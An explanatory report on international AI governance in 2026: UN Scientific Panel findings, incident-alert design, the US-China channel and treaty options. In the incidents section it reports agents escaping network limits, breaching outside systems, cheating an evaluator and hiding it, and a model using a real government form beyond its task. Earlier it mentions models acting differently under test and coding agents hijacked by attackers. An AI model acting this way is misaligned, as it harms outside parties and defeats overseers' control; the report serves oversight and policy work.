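### The case that global rules are premature

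Some critics think governments should not try to overcome these obstacles yet, partly because early rules may fix the wrong things in place. The original 2021 draft of the AI Act did not account for ChatGPT, and legislators had to rework it before passing it. The EU could do this within its ordinary procedures, but a treaty with 190 parties would be much harder to correct. Roberts and colleagues also warn that the mandates of centralised bodies are often brittle.

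Global rules could also protect the leading companies, because a large developer can spread the cost of licences and audits over hundreds of millions of users, while a new one cannot. Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suspected the leading companies of trying to rewrite the rules in their own favour, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called centralised regulation the more dangerous idea, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. Zuckerberg competes with the companies that backed it, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. Roberts and colleagues favour stronger governance, but they also think an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would be easier for industry to capture than the original, because much more money is at stake.

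Delay also does harm. If patients wait an extra year for a useful diagnostic tool, they go without its benefits, and if every country imposes the same wait, nobody can see how much was lost. When countries have different rules, they can compare the results and copy what works. National governments can also change their laws faster than a treaty body could. Courts can make companies pay for damage, and customers can leave a product that fails them. On this view, national laws, courts and markets may already provide most of the governance the world needs.

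The United States has tried the national approach. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord took far less time than a treaty, but it is voluntary, and it is unclear what happens if a company breaks its promises.

Leicht does not oppose international agreements but expects useful ones only after a shock. He notes that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. They then signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. His other model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from China and Russia, though it did not last.

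National law, liability and competition work best when the harm is limited to a company's customers or to one country. In the two-state game, state A's laws can make A careful but have no effect on state B. Liability deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and no court could collect damages for a global catastrophe. Competition rewards reliable products, but it also drives developers to race.

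The worries that a treaty would lock in outdated rules and protect established companies apply mainly to detailed requirements. A treaty could set duties to report and consult, leave technical limits to an annex that experts revise, and exempt small developers. But states can block revisions to the annex, as they have blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and a small developer may be able to build a dangerous model as computing gets cheaper.

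Waiting for a shock makes sense only if the world can recover from it. Waiting also leads to rushed agreements, and Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. The case for waiting is strong for everyday uses of AI, where governments can correct their mistakes and learn from one another, but much weaker for harms that cross borders and cannot be undone.

Both camps can support preparation. Leicht wants experts to have short, narrow proposals ready for leaders who may have to reach an agreement under time pressure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would not require either government to decide in advance whether to slow down AI development.

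## How could governments share evidence about AI and warn each other of incidents?

Sharing information is probably the easiest part of a framework to agree on, because governments can do it without giving up a product, a weapon or a lead. Scientific assessments take months to write, but they help governments agree on how large the danger is, which decides whether restraint is possible in the two-state game. The UN published its first scientific assessment of AI in July 2026. Warnings have to be fast, because news that an AI system has broken into someone's network is of little use a month later. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for fast warnings, but they have not published how it will work.

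### How the UN Scientific Panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The UN secretary-general proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

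In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors without whom it could not have done its work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. With so few donors, the Panel would struggle to fund its work if one or two withdrew because they lost interest or took offence at a finding.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and other UN agencies lend staff. Editors help with drafting and answer to the Panel on content. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings, according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

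The Panel assesses existing research. Each year it must produce a report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend any, and it may publish shorter thematic briefs between reports. It must also present its findings at every meeting of the Global Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. Like the Dialogue, it is not allowed to cover military AI. The Panel interprets this limit broadly and excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

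### What the preliminary report found

The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It published the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point.

The Panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The tests are also becoming less informative. A model may have seen the answers during training, and many tests are now so easy that they can't separate a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

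AI agents are even harder to test, because they use software tools and work for long periods with little supervision. They are also vulnerable to attack. In one study the Panel cites, attackers got widely used coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. But the capabilities that make AI dangerous in cybersecurity also help defenders. After Mozilla began using advanced models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

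Most countries have no frontier AI developer for their government to question. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of them. According to the Panel, even most rich countries lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models.

The Panel could not reach a conclusion on several questions. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but scientists don't know how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Most awkwardly for diplomats, the Panel found little evidence on whether governance instruments work, though it counted more than 40 types, from laws to voluntary codes. The report therefore offers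 little help to a government deciding which rules to copy.

### The evidence dilemma

The Panel calls the problem Tharman described in his lecture the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers wait for clear evidence, they may lose the chance to prevent harm, but if they act early, they may write rules against the wrong danger.

The Panel's assessments can go out of date quickly. According to one study in its first report, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first. At that pace, the tasks would become about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long between reports. A government still relying on the July report in May would be using evidence about systems much less capable than those in use.

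Governments are waiting partly for test results that companies already have, so a duty to share them would get evidence to governments sooner without any new research. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable" and discusses other remedies: more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring of systems after release. Monitoring includes incident reports, which can alert officials to a problem before researchers have had time to study it.

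Politicians could also misuse the dilemma to defend almost any rule, by saying that proof would come too late. That argument is stronger for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a duty to report incidents, than for expensive restrictions that would be hard to lift if the danger turned out to be small.

### An older assessment with the same chair

The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma. Governments commissioned this older assessment at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it too. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it.

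The Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks this creates and how developers and governments can manage them. The Panel's report also covers jobs, schools, farming, languages and children's rights. At a session during the New Delhi summit, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since the Safety Report's 2025 edition, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later, the Panel also gave agents a prominent place.

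That agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two assessments have the same chair and the Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its findings. Governments still have reasons to want both. The Safety Report has more room for technical detail on each risk. The Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, and it draws attention to dangers far from the frontier of AI development. In one of its examples, a machine translation into Tigrinya told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. Seven to nine million people speak Tigrinya in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

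### Independence and political acceptance

Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped produce, but scientists are freer to report unwelcome evidence if governments stay out. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC gives governments a large role, including approval of its summaries. The developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the AI Panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence, and the Panel ended up far more independent than the IPCC.

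The Panel can therefore publish findings that governments dislike, but governments can also ignore them more easily. Its independence also did not persuade the United States, which voted against the Panel's appointment. The Panel could invite governments to comment on its drafts and publish its replies to their comments, without letting them block findings. It would have to keep the comment period short to stay faster than the IPCC.

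Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Excluding them would have deprived the Panel of knowledge that few outsiders have, but their membership makes clear rules on conflicts of interest more important. In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments sets such rules. The General Assembly's resolution left open how the Panel would settle its own procedures, because governments could not agree on more detail.

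The Panel's main tool for keeping up with events is the thematic brief. It published the first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events covered, as an "advance unedited version" that the Panel can update. Oweke points out that experts check the briefs less thoroughly than the annual report. This is a reasonable trade-off for speed if governments treat a brief as a first account, but basing permanent rules on it would be risky. The Panel also plans briefs on AI and the environment, on child safety, and on whether governance instruments work.

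### The incidents of 2026

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The agents also communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

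In June 2026, during another OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the case about three months later, on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

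In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

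None of these cases is known to have injured anyone. All three happened while companies were training or testing models, so a reporting rule that covered only released products would have missed them. In each case, the model reached a computer system outside the company.

People disagree about what the Hugging Face breach means. The Panel uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present at OpenAI. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, so negotiators still do not know at what point the danger begins.

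*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the Panel treats a company's failure as a technical mystery, when the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The paper argues that harmful shortcuts follow logically when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and leave the limits weak. It also criticises the Panel for describing agents as if they had motives, and calls for governments to rely more on corporate liability.

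They are right that liability does not depend on settling what goes on inside a model. But their explanation is closer to the Panel's than they suggest. The Panel also blames training methods, and its press release gives neglected basic security as the immediate lesson. Better security might have contained the agents, but it would not explain why training produced agents that tried to get out. Investigators need to examine both the security and the training, which they can do only if the company reports what happened.

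At present, companies largely decide how, when and what to report about AI incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. California has a mandatory reporting law, but officials there said the Hugging Face breach did not meet its threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated the breach, but GovAI says that the investigations so far have been voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions.

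Hoefer reports that, after the visa case, a new White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents at their Washington summit in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the summit. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Instead, the two governments described the channel in separate statements on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety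 channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The Chinese and American statements use different terms. China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a way to communicate about AI-related incidents. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had preferred that term to "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter in an emergency. For example, if an ordinary commercial model disrupted a power grid, Chinese officials might expect a call about an AI incident, while American officials might decide that the model was not super intelligence.

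Before the next round of talks in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, EconoTimes reports. He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject.

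Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this. The talks added broad principles, but the governments have still not published instructions for using the channel, including what counts as a serious incident, who staffs it, how quickly a warning must go out and what either side must do after receiving one.

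They may have settled some of this in private. A telephone number can reasonably stay secret, but the triggers for a warning cannot, because companies will usually be the first to notice an incident and need to know what to report. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

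Washington and Moscow had a similar problem. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on a specific duty to use it until 1971. Under the 1971 agreement, which is only a few pages long, each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

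A hotline between governments is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China may have refused for political reasons, and an AI incident could easily happen at an equally tense moment. Routine messages between technical staff would help, since they are easier to keep up during a dispute than calls between ministers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although he expects distrust to slow progress.

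Even if the channel between these two countries worked perfectly, most of the world would get no warning. Australia, for example, is not part of it, although an American company's model entered an Australian government system. The Panel notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. A wider system could begin with a few countries, but it would have to let others join.

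### What an alert system needs

An alert system first needs a definition of an incident. The definition should cover events during training and testing, as the 2026 cases show, and describe what happened without assigning a cause. If a company had to decide whether its model was "misaligned" before reporting, it would spend the first day on the same question that divides the Panel and its critics. A workable definition might be that an AI system acted outside the limits its operator had set, or helped someone else do so, and that this harmed people or reached computer systems belonging to others. Theft of a model would need its own category, because the thief can use the model to cause harm later.

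Most incidents under such a definition would be minor, so the system also needs a severity threshold. California counts a loss of control as critical if it causes death or injury. That test is clear, but an incident meets it only after someone has been harmed. A test based only on what might have happened would cover too many incidents, since almost any failure could have been worse.

A lower threshold for warning other governments catches more dangerous incidents but also produces more false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies report 1,000 incidents to their governments in a year, and ten of them are dangerous to other countries. A low threshold catches nine of the ten but also lets through 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Foreign governments then receive about 59 alerts, of which 15% are real. A higher threshold catches seven of the ten and lets through 1% of the 990,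 or about ten. In that case 41% of the alerts are real, but foreign governments aren't warned about three dangerous incidents.

Using two reporting thresholds would avoid much of this problem. Incidents that met the lower one would go into a shared log, which specialists could search for patterns, and those that met the higher one would set off an immediate alert. Officials could borrow the two-answer rule of the health regulations for the higher threshold and require an alert when an incident meets two of three tests: it is serious, it is unexpected, or it could affect other countries. The Australian case would have required an alert even if officials had judged the harm slight, because the model's behaviour was unexpected and the incident had already crossed a border.

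Each country needs a contact point staffed day and night. The duty officer must be able to understand a technical report, reach the developer and send a warning abroad without waiting for a minister's approval. Regular test messages would show whether the line works and help the people at each end get to know one another. The same office should receive reports from companies, since every extra step delays the warning.

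A time limit for reporting incidents needs a clear starting point, which should be when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident. If the clock starts only once a company has confirmed the incident, the company can delay by investigating slowly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. That suits a regulator that wants a careful account, but it is slow for warning another country when an AI agent may still be inside its systems. A first notice within 24 hours could cover what happened, where, whether it has stopped and what others should look for, with a fuller report later.

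People and companies will report their mistakes only if reporting does not ruin them. Aviation has a useful model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A reporting system for AI could also protect engineers who report over their managers' heads, and shield companies that report promptly from extra penalties. Tucker and colleagues would have reason to worry if these protections became an amnesty. Victims should therefore keep their right to sue, and a company that hid an incident should pay more than one that reported it.

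Governments that report accidents also need protection, because they may face sanctions or their AI companies may lose customers, much as South Africa lost flights after reporting Omicron. They may also fear that a rival will learn about their models or a weakness in their defences. Members could agree not to impose trade restrictions solely because of a report, and to limit the first notice to what others need to protect themselves. A rival might still exploit the information, so the most sensitive cases would probably stay between the countries directly involved.

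Finally, an alert must oblige somebody to act. The developer should stop the system, keep its records and help those affected. The government that receives the alert should confirm receipt, check its own networks and ask questions before it retaliates. Independent investigators should then establish the cause and publish the lessons that are safe to share. The slow response to the COVID-19 alarm suggests that getting people to act on an alert may be the hardest part to secure.

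### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a company in Country A is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the ordering system of a hospital supplier in Country B and changes some deliveries. A company in Country C runs the same model. With all six parts in place, the response might go as follows.

| Time | What happens | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An engineer notices traffic to an outside network, stops the test and saves the records | Duty to act |
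| Hour 3 | The company concludes that the agent probably entered another firm's system, which counts as an incident even during a test | Definition |
| Hour 5 | A manager wants to wait for certainty, but the engineer may report anyway and does | Protection for those who report |
| Hour 6 | A duty officer in Country A receives the report | Contact point |
| Hour 8 | The officer can't yet tell how serious the incident is, but it is unexpected and has crossed a border, so it requires an alert | Severity threshold |
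| Hour 10 | Country A warns B and C, well within the 24-hour limit | Time limit |
| Hour 11 | B confirms receipt, and the supplier checks its orders by telephone; C asks its company to suspend the model | Duty to act |
| Day 30 | Independent investigators publish a first account, and the UN Scientific Panel can use it as evidence | Duty to act |

The hospitals get the right supplies because the warning arrives before the next delivery. If the agent had acted within seconds, even ten hours would have been too slow, and only the supplier's own security could have helped. An alert system limits how far an incident spreads and how often it happens again, but it cannot replace safe testing.

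Under the arrangements of December 2026, the response would depend largely on which countries were involved. If A were the United States and B were Australia, the White House would expect the company to tell American officials, but the channel with China would not help the Australian supplier. If B were China, the American duty officer would have a channel but no published rule on when to use it. Meanwhile, Chinese security staff might find an American intruder in a system that hospitals depend on, and would have to decide for themselves whether it was an accident.

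## Which AI risks need international rules, and what would the rules say?

An alert can limit the damage from an AI incident, but it takes a rule that people follow to prevent one. Rules are also much harder to negotiate than alerts, so governments have good reason to keep international ones for risks that national law cannot handle. Four questions help to identify those risks:

1. Does the harm cross borders?
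2. Can one state prevent it alone?
3. Is the harm severe or irreversible?
4. Can negotiators define the conduct they want to forbid?

Countries need each other's help if a harm crosses borders and no state can prevent it alone. Treaties are slow to correct, so a binding one makes sense mainly where the harm would be worse than the damage a badly drafted rule could do. A flat ban won't work if nobody can define the forbidden conduct, but negotiators can still require tests or safeguards.

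### Sorting eight risks

| Risk | Crosses borders? | Can one state prevent it? | Severe or irreversible? | Can a rule define it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring | Rarely | Yes | Serious, but courts can correct it | Yes | National law |
| Job loss | Partly, through trade | Partly | Severe for many, partly reversible | No | National law, with money for poorer countries |
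| Election misinformation | Often | Partly | Sometimes | Only narrowly | Mostly national law |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes, if it hits hospitals or power grids | Partly | International rules |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | The weapon, yes; AI's help, partly | International rules |
| AI in nuclear command | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | International rules |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | International rules |
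| Loss of human control | Yes | No | Possibly permanent | Not yet | International rules |

Bias in hiring happens in every country, but a Brazilian court can order a Brazilian employer to pay damages for it whatever other countries do. Job loss is harder for one country to control. A call centre in Manila may lose its contracts to software from California, and the Philippines cannot regulate the seller. But any ban on replacing workers would also ban ordinary gains in productivity. The Philippines needs money to retrain and support people more than it needs a ban.

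Tharman put misinformation on both of his lists of the worst risks. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, calls it an "information Armageddon" in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), and argues that people who cannot tell fact from fiction cannot have a democracy. But governments disagree about what is false, and some would welcome a misinformation treaty as a way to silence their opponents. A narrower rule could forbid states from running covert AI campaigns in other countries' elections.

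A country can keep AI out of its own nuclear command and renounce autonomous weapons, but it can't protect itself from a rival that does neither. A ban on AI in nuclear launch is easier to define than a ban on autonomous weapons. Many warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles without an operator approving each shot, and few navies would give them up, so a weapons ban has to distinguish these guns from machines that hunt people.

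*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts risks by scope (from one person to the whole world) and severity (from adaptable to fatal). Its focus on weaponisation and loss of control fits the table. But scope measures only how many people a risk affects, so a risk can rank high even if every country could deal with it at home.

The four questions also miss abuses by a government against its own citizens. A government that uses AI to watch and score them harms people inside its borders and could stop at any time, so under this test the matter belongs to national law, which leaves it to the government doing the harm. Human rights treaties exist for such cases, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is one of them.

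### How strong is the evidence for the worst risks?

The newest evidence concerns loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other co-chair, told UN News in July 2026 that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing. He said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", as Global Issues reports. This doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but since the Hugging Face breach, governments have had a real incident to consider as well as theory.

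For biological weapons, the case for international rules depends more on the size of the harm than on its probability. The Panel could not say how much AI raises that probability, but one careless country would be enough to cause the harm, and a pathogen cannot be recalled once released. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and its drafters did not have software in mind. The treaty body for chemical weapons has gone further and began listing ways to misuse AI in a March 2026 report, according to the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines.

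US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was arguing for keeping America's lead, so his word alone is weak evidence, and the Australian case is better. But the same abilities help defenders, as Mozilla found. A ban on models that can find software flaws would therefore also take them away from the people defending networks. A sensible rule would instead control who gets access to the most capable models and when.

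### Five kinds of rule

The wording in this table is illustrative and shows how each kind of rule might read in a treaty.

| Kind of rule | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Red line | No state may let an AI system decide to use a nuclear weapon. |
| Capability threshold | If tests show that a model can give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer must block that help and secure the model against theft before anyone else uses it. |
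| Testing before release | Nobody may release a frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested it and a regulator has accepted the results. |
| Licensing | Nobody may begin a training run above a set size without a licence, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw. |
| Halt or cap | Nobody may train a model above a set size until the parties agree that developers can do so safely. |

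Red lines are easy to explain and can last for decades, but they suit only conduct that negotiators can describe in advance. Capability thresholds leave a technology legal and attach duties to it as it becomes more dangerous. Leading companies already use them. OpenAI, for example, says in its framework that it will halt development of a model above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes replacing each company's own definitions with common, stricter ones.

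A regulator can apply a capability threshold only after learning what a model can do, which may be after its release. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Only models that take more than a set number of operations to train get extra scrutiny. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, as the emerging standard and expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only a few models.

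Raising the compute threshold over time keeps the regulatory burden low, but it can exempt models with known dangerous capabilities. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A model trained with that much compute would then fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶, and even further below one that had risen. A rising threshold is a reasonable way to watch for unknown capabilities at the frontier, but a rule about a known danger, such as help with pathogens, needs a capability test that also applies to smaller models.

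Under required testing, which Belfield calls "release gate" regulation, a regulator could respond to bad results by demanding more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Such a rule would have applied too late to prevent the 2026 incidents, which all happened before release or during tests. Belfield also proposes that developers assess the risks before a large training run and make a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, developers might need a regulator's approval before starting the run, as companies do for rocket launches. Assessing the risks this early is difficult because the developer has to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

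Licensing gives a regulator the most power because the regulator can refuse a licence. Belfield would enforce it by preventing developers that refuse oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks the burden would be small, since only five to ten companies would need a licence and compliance would cost them little compared with the training itself. That answers the fear that licences would crush small developers, but only while frontier training remains expensive. Belfield accepts that the scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

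A halt stops frontier development everywhere, while a cap lets anyone continue below a limit. A cap set at the level of today's best models would let Chinese developers catch up, so Beijing might find it easier to accept than a halt. Any cap on compute becomes weaker as methods improve, so negotiators would have to lower it regularly. They would also have to agree on the conditions for ending it, or a temporary measure could become permanent by default.

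### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). By mid-2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

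The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It gives ten examples but endorses none of them. Six concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and four concern what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves. Leaving the red lines open made the call easier to sign, because people worried about autonomous weapons and people worried about chatbots that manipulate children could both support it without agreeing on any specific prohibition.

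The campaign says that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six concerns: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Their agreement is useful to negotiators, but "independently" is too strong because the campaign convened all the workshops.

Global Call for AI Red Lines has supporters on both sides of the US-China rivalry. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of frontier models, signed as an organisation. Bengio and Ressa, who chair the UN Scientific Panel, also signed. That could become awkward, because the call suggests that the Panel publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, and its chairs have already said publicly what policy they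 want.

The United States is the most important opponent of global rules. In the week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. President Trump has maintained that position. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

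Governments are about to miss the deadline. The campaign had also described a smaller step for the end of 2026: the General Assembly or a group of willing ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Finland's call in September comes closest to that step, but Finland asked UN members only to explore an institution.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a poor comparison for AI, although campaigners point out that it succeeded without the largest military powers. Dozens of countries made or laid landmines, so a treaty among willing states removed a large share of the problem. Two countries build most frontier AI, so a treaty would cover little of it if both stayed out.

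### Framework conventions and calls for a pause

Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. It would commit states to the aims of sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Separate protocols would contain the detailed rules, so states could agree on urgent matters without settling everything else.

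The proposed protocol on public safety and security would set rules according to risk. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation. Developers of higher-risk AI would need licences based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. The protocol would also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could start, but every country would eventually have to join.

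These bodies would fill at least two of AI's four empty cells, checking and dispute settlement. The plan's weak point is the joint laboratory. It would require the United States and China to do their most valuable research together or give it up, while Washington is tightening limits on Chinese access to chips. Someone would also have to judge how dangerous a system would be before anyone built it.

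The researchers who made the proposal called their recommendations preliminary. In September 2026, Singapore asked states to explore a framework convention but left its contents open. American hostility to global regulation is an obstacle to both the researchers' version and Singapore's.

The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to be fatal. The agreement, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that could make the limit useless. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

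The employee-signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself, and Mark Zuckerberg opposed even that request. Singapore's leaders think a halt is unrealistic, and neither the US nor China has backed one.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is much broader. One country can block a decision in the UN weapons talks, but the 98 states that backed a treaty in Geneva could negotiate it outside those talks. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States.

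### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The clearest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima agreement required little of either country. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important statement, but adds that it did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control.

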